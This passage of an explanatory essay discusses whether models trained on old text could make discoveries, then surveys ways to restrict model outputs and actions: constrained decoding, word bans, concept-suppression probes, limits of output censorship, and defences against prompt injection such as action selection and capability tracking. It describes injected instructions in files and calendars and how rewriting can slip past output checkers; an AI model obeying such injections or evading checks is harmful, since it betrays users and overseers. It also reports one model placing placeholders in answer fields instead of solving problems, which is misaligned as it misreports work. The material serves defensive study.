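Combining hints may be easier than inventing a concept that nobody has had. Levine and colleagues quote a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People often call this the Einstein test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that a language model would fail it, and bases the argument on a distinction between three ways of reasoning:

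- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Magnets pull iron and this stone is a magnet, so it will pull iron.
- Induction draws a rule from many cases. All the magnets so far have pulled iron, so magnets pull iron.
- Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. This stone pulls iron, so perhaps it has some property that other stones lack.

Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, but thinks neither could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the existing theory fails to fit, and the only known exception to Newton's theory was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction could not have supplied the new principles either, because it has to start from them.

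According to Zahavy, Einstein got his principles by imagining physical experiences. A person falling from a roof feels no weight, and a person in a closed box accelerating through space feels the same pull as someone standing on Earth. From this Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. He also wrote that words "do not seem to play any role in my mechanism of thought". Zahavy concludes that language alone is not enough, and that an AI would need a simulated world where it could act and observe the results.

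If Zahavy is right, leaving words out of the training text would matter little, since words could not have produced the leap anyway. But prediction error is not the only thing that can prompt a new theory. Zahavy accepts that a language model might notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, and that it could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. A model could then propose many sets of assumptions, work out what follows from each, and discard those that contradict known facts. Zahavy replies that choosing the right assumptions takes more than logical consistency, but he does not rule out that a large search, guided by what physicists already knew, could find them.

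It is also unclear how much physical experience a model would need. People have described falling, lifts and weightlessness in great detail, and a model can learn from those descriptions. Zahavy supports his case with Vafa and colleagues' network, which predicted orbits well but did not find Newton's law of force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues later weakened that example by showing that a similar network represented the force once they changed how it received the positions.

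Recent mathematics is a harder test of Zahavy's view. He mentions systems that had solved open research questions by 2025, and AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in the field. These proofs do not directly refute him, because proving a stated conjecture from fixed axioms is deduction, which he already expected AI to master. But a difficult proof can require defining a new kind of object, and the axioms do not indicate which definition will help. Zahavy himself thinks mathematics also needs leaps, although ones that start from abstract structures instead of physical sensations.

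If an AI's proof depended on a useful concept missing from its training text, that would be strong evidence that AI can form new concepts. To confirm that the concept came from the AI, mathematicians would have to compare the ideas in the proof with earlier work and check what the people who guided the system contributed. Even then, the proof would not show whether AI can find new principles of physics.

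Most of the knowledge that developers want to keep from a model doesn't require a leap like general relativity. Somebody has already discovered it, its foundations are in ordinary textbooks, and a model would only have to combine them. The experiments with cities and coins are closer to that task.

### What small models cannot settle

Larger models may succeed where existing historical models have failed. Talkie, for example, had difficulty with Python, but it has 13 billion weights and was trained on a noisy corpus. Abilities that small models lack can appear in larger ones of the same family. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Japanese models with 110 million and 336 million weights predicted real history no better than invented history, but one with 1.3 billion weights predicted real history better.

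Success would also be hard to interpret unless the corpus were free of later text. If a model trained on text up to 1911 produced the equations of general relativity, the first explanation to rule out would be that the corpus included a misdated physics book. Researchers would have to search the corpus for later physics, check that the prompts did not hint at the answer, and repeat the test with other discoveries.

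Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger historical model in the summer of 2026, roughly as capable as GPT-3 from 2020. Liu's October 2026 list of historical models includes talkie but no successor. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT from 2022. Unless developers learn to train much more capable models on the same text, historical models will remain too weak to show what the strongest systems could work out from it.

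## Restricting the language a model may answer or act in

Developers can restrict what a model says and does even when they cannot be sure what it has worked out. They can build these restrictions into the software around a finished model, whatever text it trained on. A program can enforce some of them perfectly, but no program can enforce others in every case.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

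Grammar-constrained decoding makes a model's output follow a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are allowed. Developers mostly use it to get answers in formats that other software can read, such as JSON, which labels each piece of data. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, set out the procedure, which repeats for every token:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
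2. A separate program works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
3. The program divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they sum to one again.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

Suppose a model has read that someone is holding a dark stone near a nail and a coin, and has to report what happens. The grammar has two rules, in which the vertical bar means "or":

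answer → "the" object "moves" | "nothing" "moves"
object → "nail" | "coin"

These rules allow exactly three sentences. Suppose the model's first-token probabilities are 0.5 for "magnetism", 0.3 for "the" and 0.1 for "nothing". The grammar allows only the last two, so Z is 0.4 and their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. After "the", the model gives "magnet" 0.6, "nail" 0.3 and "coin" 0.1. The grammar forbids "magnet", so "nail" gets 0.75 and "coin" 0.25. Only "moves" can follow either of them. Suppose that without the grammar, the model would give "moves" a probability of 0.5 after "nail" or "coin" and 0.9 after "nothing".

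| Sentence | Probability without the grammar | Share among the three sentences | Probability with the grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| the nail moves | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045 | 30% | 56% |
| the coin moves | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015 | 10% | 19% |
| nothing moves | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 60% | 25% |

Without the grammar, the model is more likely to write "nothing moves" than either of the other two allowed sentences, but with the grammar it usually writes "the nail moves". Most of the probability of "the" came from sentences about the magnet, which the grammar ruled out one token later. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call the procedure myopic because it does not account for what can follow an allowed token. Other methods approximate the shares in the third column, since calculating them exactly is impractical for a real grammar.

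### Effects on the quality of answers

The distortion accounts for only a small part of the drop in scores. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. The models averaged 61.5% when they could answer freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON. Enforcing the format with a grammar lowered the average further, to 55.7%. Most of the loss disappeared when a model first answered freely and then put its answer into the required format.

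Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, scored 59 points lower in mathematics when a grammar enforced XML, another data format. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem, instead of doing the calculation. An older model in the same family did not do this with the same prompt and grammar, so the cause was probably GPT-5.4 nano's training.

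Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking tokens cannot make a correct answer less likely if the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. For an answer of T tokens:

P(correct answer, with grammar) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the division cannot lower the probability. If "nothing moves" is correct in the example above, its probability rises from 0.09 to 0.25. The wrong answer "the nail moves" gains more, so the proof does not guarantee that the model will usually be right.

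In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, grammars improved accuracy, most of all when the rules included information about the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the grammar required exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", which the grammar turned into "oyaa". This requirement raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B from 53.6% to 71.0%. Nguyen and colleagues also marked badly formatted answers as wrong, while Lee and colleagues tried to find the answer in them anyway. These differences probably explain why one study found a gain from grammars and the other a small loss.

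A restricted output language can limit what a model works out if the model has nowhere else to write its intermediate steps. *The Format Tax* cites a 2025 proof by Banerjee and colleagues that a model with a finite set of possible outputs and no room for reasoning can solve only the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models are especially likely to need a scratchpad, and that a rigid format can produce a wrong answer in valid form. A developer who wants to restrict only expression should therefore let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to its final answer.

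### Banning a word

A program can ban a word in the same way, by setting a token's probability to zero whenever that token would complete the word. This cannot remove the concept from the model, because the program acts after the model has computed its activations. For any given text, those activations are the same with or without the ban.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether models could express a judgement without the usual words for it. They asked four small models to label film reviews "positive" or "negative", then blocked both words and allowed only ten others, such as "good", "enjoyable", "bad" and "disappointing". The prompt did not mention the change. Accuracy fell by about 6 to 9 points, from 94.6% to 85.8% for the best model. The models had evidently judged most reviews correctly and could usually express the judgement with one of the substitute words.

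Developers often ban a subject by telling the model not to mention it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) examines how this instruction affects the model's internal representation of that subject. The title refers to a 1987 psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear found the thought hard to avoid.

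The researchers built a library of 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm. The library contains names and indirect descriptions for each concept, along with 986 example sentences. Of these, 408 express a concept, 408 are similar sentences that leave it out, and 170 are near misses, such as one about an "arctic predator". The researchers used the examples to train probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They then gave the model 136 prompts, such as a request to describe an arctic environment, and added different instructions about the concept.

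The probes gave each concept a score between 0 and 1. When the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, the score in an early layer was 0.16 for prompts without the concept, 0.76 for prompts that asked for it and 0.79 for prompts that banned it. The high score for banned concepts is weak evidence on its own, because a prompt that bans white bears contains the words "white bear". But the score was also high, at 0.66, when the prompt banned only a description, such as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. Scores in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B were also much higher for banned descriptions than for prompts without the concept.

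The activations at the last token should be more informative, since by then the model has read the whole instruction. In an early layer, the probe's score there was 0.39 for prompts without the concept and 0.67 for prompts that banned it, but the difference shrank in later layers. Prompts that asked for the concept scored only 0.37 in the same early layer, so this probe may have responded partly to the wording of a ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not alter the activations, so their results do not show whether the model uses the concept to obey the instruction. The results do make it likely that a model represents a banned concept when it reads the ban.

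The researchers also measured whether the meaning of a banned concept leaked into the model's answers.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Answers that named the concept | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Include the concept | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Do not mention the concept | 0% | 0.284 |
| Do not mention or allude to a description of it | 0% | 0.282 |
| Do not mention something unrelated | 12.3% | 0.299 |

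In matched comparisons, a direct ban raised the similarity by 0.012 over no instruction, a tenth of the rise from asking for the concept. Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage, and for self-harm they describe answers that turned to crisis management and psychiatric care. But the similarity was higher still when the model had to avoid something unrelated, such as flowers, so the small rise may come from adding any ban to the prompt. The 0% figures also exclude answers that broke the ban. The direct-ban results cover 375 answers, compared with 408 for no instruction, so the ban may have failed in up to 8% of cases.

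### Checking meaning and checking a list

Instead of banning words, a developer could let the model write freely and have a second program block any text with a forbidden meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no such program can work in every case. Their first argument concerns outputs that are computer programs, and it relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a developer permits some behaviours and forbids others, then:

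no algorithm can decide, for every program M, whether the behaviour of M is permitted

Whether a program will ever print a certain forbidden sentence is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. If a checker could, it could also tell whether any program A that prints nothing will finish. Adding an instruction at the end of A to print the forbidden sentence creates a new program that prints it exactly when A finishes, so checking the new program would settle whether A finishes. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no algorithm can settle this for every such program.

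The theorem assumes programs of any length and computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real outputs and computers, which are finite. They cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. The theorem also does not rule out a checker that is right about most programs, or one that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. The second kind never lets a forbidden program through, but it blocks many harmless ones.

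Glukhov and colleagues make another argument, which applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can follow any instruction for rewriting its output, and that the reader may know how to interpret the result while the checker does not. The meaning then depends on the reader as well as the text, as it did with "May 35th", so a checker that has only the text cannot determine it. The researchers note that models of the time often made mistakes in such rewriting. Their argument also covers only checkers that examine the output alone, and a developer who can examine the prompt or the model's activations has more information.

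By contrast, a computer can easily check whether a text is on a fixed list by comparing it with each entry. Glukhov and colleagues describe an email assistant that can answer only with templates that people have read and approved in advance. One template states that a certain sender requests a meeting on a certain date. A language model can choose the template, but the names and dates inserted into it need separate checks.

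An assistant limited to approved templates can't say anything its designers did not foresee, even if it would be harmless or useful. If users also have to choose their requests from a list, and the model always gives the same answer to the same request, the developer could replace the model with a table of requests and answers. Approving each template separately may not be enough to prevent harm, since several harmless answers can be harmful in combination, and checking every possible combination could take far too much work.

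### How much a restricted answer can carry

A fixed list also limits how much information an answer can contain. As with single words, the limit in bits is log₂ of the number of possibilities. For 16 templates without slots, and for 20 words from a vocabulary of 130, it is:

log₂ 16 = 4 bits  20 × log₂ 130 ≈ 140 bits

The second answer uses a vocabulary as small as Toki Pona's, but it can still take about 10⁴² different forms, too many for anyone to approve in advance. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry about 312 bits. The small vocabulary reduces that limit by only a little more than half, while the 16 templates reduce it by nearly 99%, and a person could read them all in a few minutes.

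The limit applies to each answer, so 100 choices among the 16 templates could carry up to 400 bits. A template slot that accepts any day of the year adds about 8.5 bits, and one that accepts free text removes the practical limit. The calculation also leaves out other things an observer could measure, such as how long the model took to answer.

A low limit helps stop a model from passing on something long, such as a weapon design or a password database. It offers little protection when a single choice matters. If an engineer asks whether a reactor is safe to restart, a yes-or-no answer contains only one bit, but a wrong answer could be disastrous.

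*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one-bit answers as a security measure. An agent is a model that can take actions with software tools, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text the agent will read. In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but couldn't use it to give the agent new instructions.

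### Restricting actions

When a model acts, it sends a request to another program, the interpreter, which carries it out. Suppose A is the set of actions the interpreter is able to perform. If the interpreter is correct, then:

for every possible request y, the interpreter performs an action in A or refuses

This holds for every request, so it does not depend on the model's knowledge, goals or representations. If A contains only read-only database queries, the interpreter cannot change the database, whatever concepts the model represents.

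Database software has offered this kind of restriction for decades. PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, has a read-only mode that blocks commands that add, change or delete rows in ordinary tables, as well as all commands that create, alter or remove tables (*SET TRANSACTION*). This definition of "read-only" still allows writes to temporary tables, and the documentation warns that the mode "does not prevent all writes to disk". The developer must also make sure that the model can't turn the mode off, for example by giving the model an account without permission to change anything.

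Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same principle to agents, which they call the action-selector pattern. A customer service agent might choose among three actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order or directing the customer to the page for changing a password. The results of these actions do not go back to the model, so instructions hidden in them cannot influence it. This restriction also makes the agent much less useful. A file-organising assistant built this way would lose most of its ability to search by meaning, because it could not read the files.

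A richer language of actions needs a checker that can examine whole programs. Linux has had one since 2014 as part of eBPF, a system that lets users run small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), a verifier checks every program before it runs. It rejects, for example, a program that stores the number 1 and then tries to use it as a memory address (*eBPF verifier*, Linux kernel documentation). It also rejects loops, although newer versions accept some that they can show will end. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a verifier, because the verifier is allowed to reject harmless programs.

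*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for AI agents. The agent can act only by writing short programs in a restricted version of Scala, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. To open a file or use the network, a program needs a capability, a value that grants permission and that the program can't create itself. Secret files come in a sealed wrapper. The agent can apply a function to the contents, but the compiler rejects any function that uses a capability, and the result stays in the wrapper. An agent can therefore have a trusted local model summarise a secret report for the user without receiving the text of the report or the summary.

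The researchers tried to make two agents reveal secrets in 131 trials each. In most trials they hid malicious instructions in files, and in the others they asked for the secrets directly or under a false pretext. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11 without the wrapper, and neither revealed any with it. The system also blocked all but one attack in a standard set of prompt-injection tests that the researchers adapted to it.

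The agents performed about as well or better under the restriction. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 points higher when they wrote restricted Scala than with ordinary tool use. On a test of fixing software, the one model tested scored 41.7% with the restriction and 43.3% without it. The models could still reason in any words, since the compiler checked only the programs they submitted. *LACUNA* (2026) describes a related system in which a model fills gaps in a larger program, and the code it writes can use only the permissions available at each gap.

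All these guarantees depend on the software that enforces them. Odersky and colleagues have to trust the compiler, their library of capabilities, the system that runs the programs and the local model that reads secret files. Such software can contain mistakes. In 2020, researchers found one in the eBPF verifier that let programs read and write kernel memory they should not have been able to reach. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses this problem with an agent interpreter whose security properties have computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover how information flows between trusted and untrusted data, but not what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

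Permitted actions can still do harm even if the interpreter is perfect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it reads anything, the assistant commits to opening the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in the calendar cannot add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.
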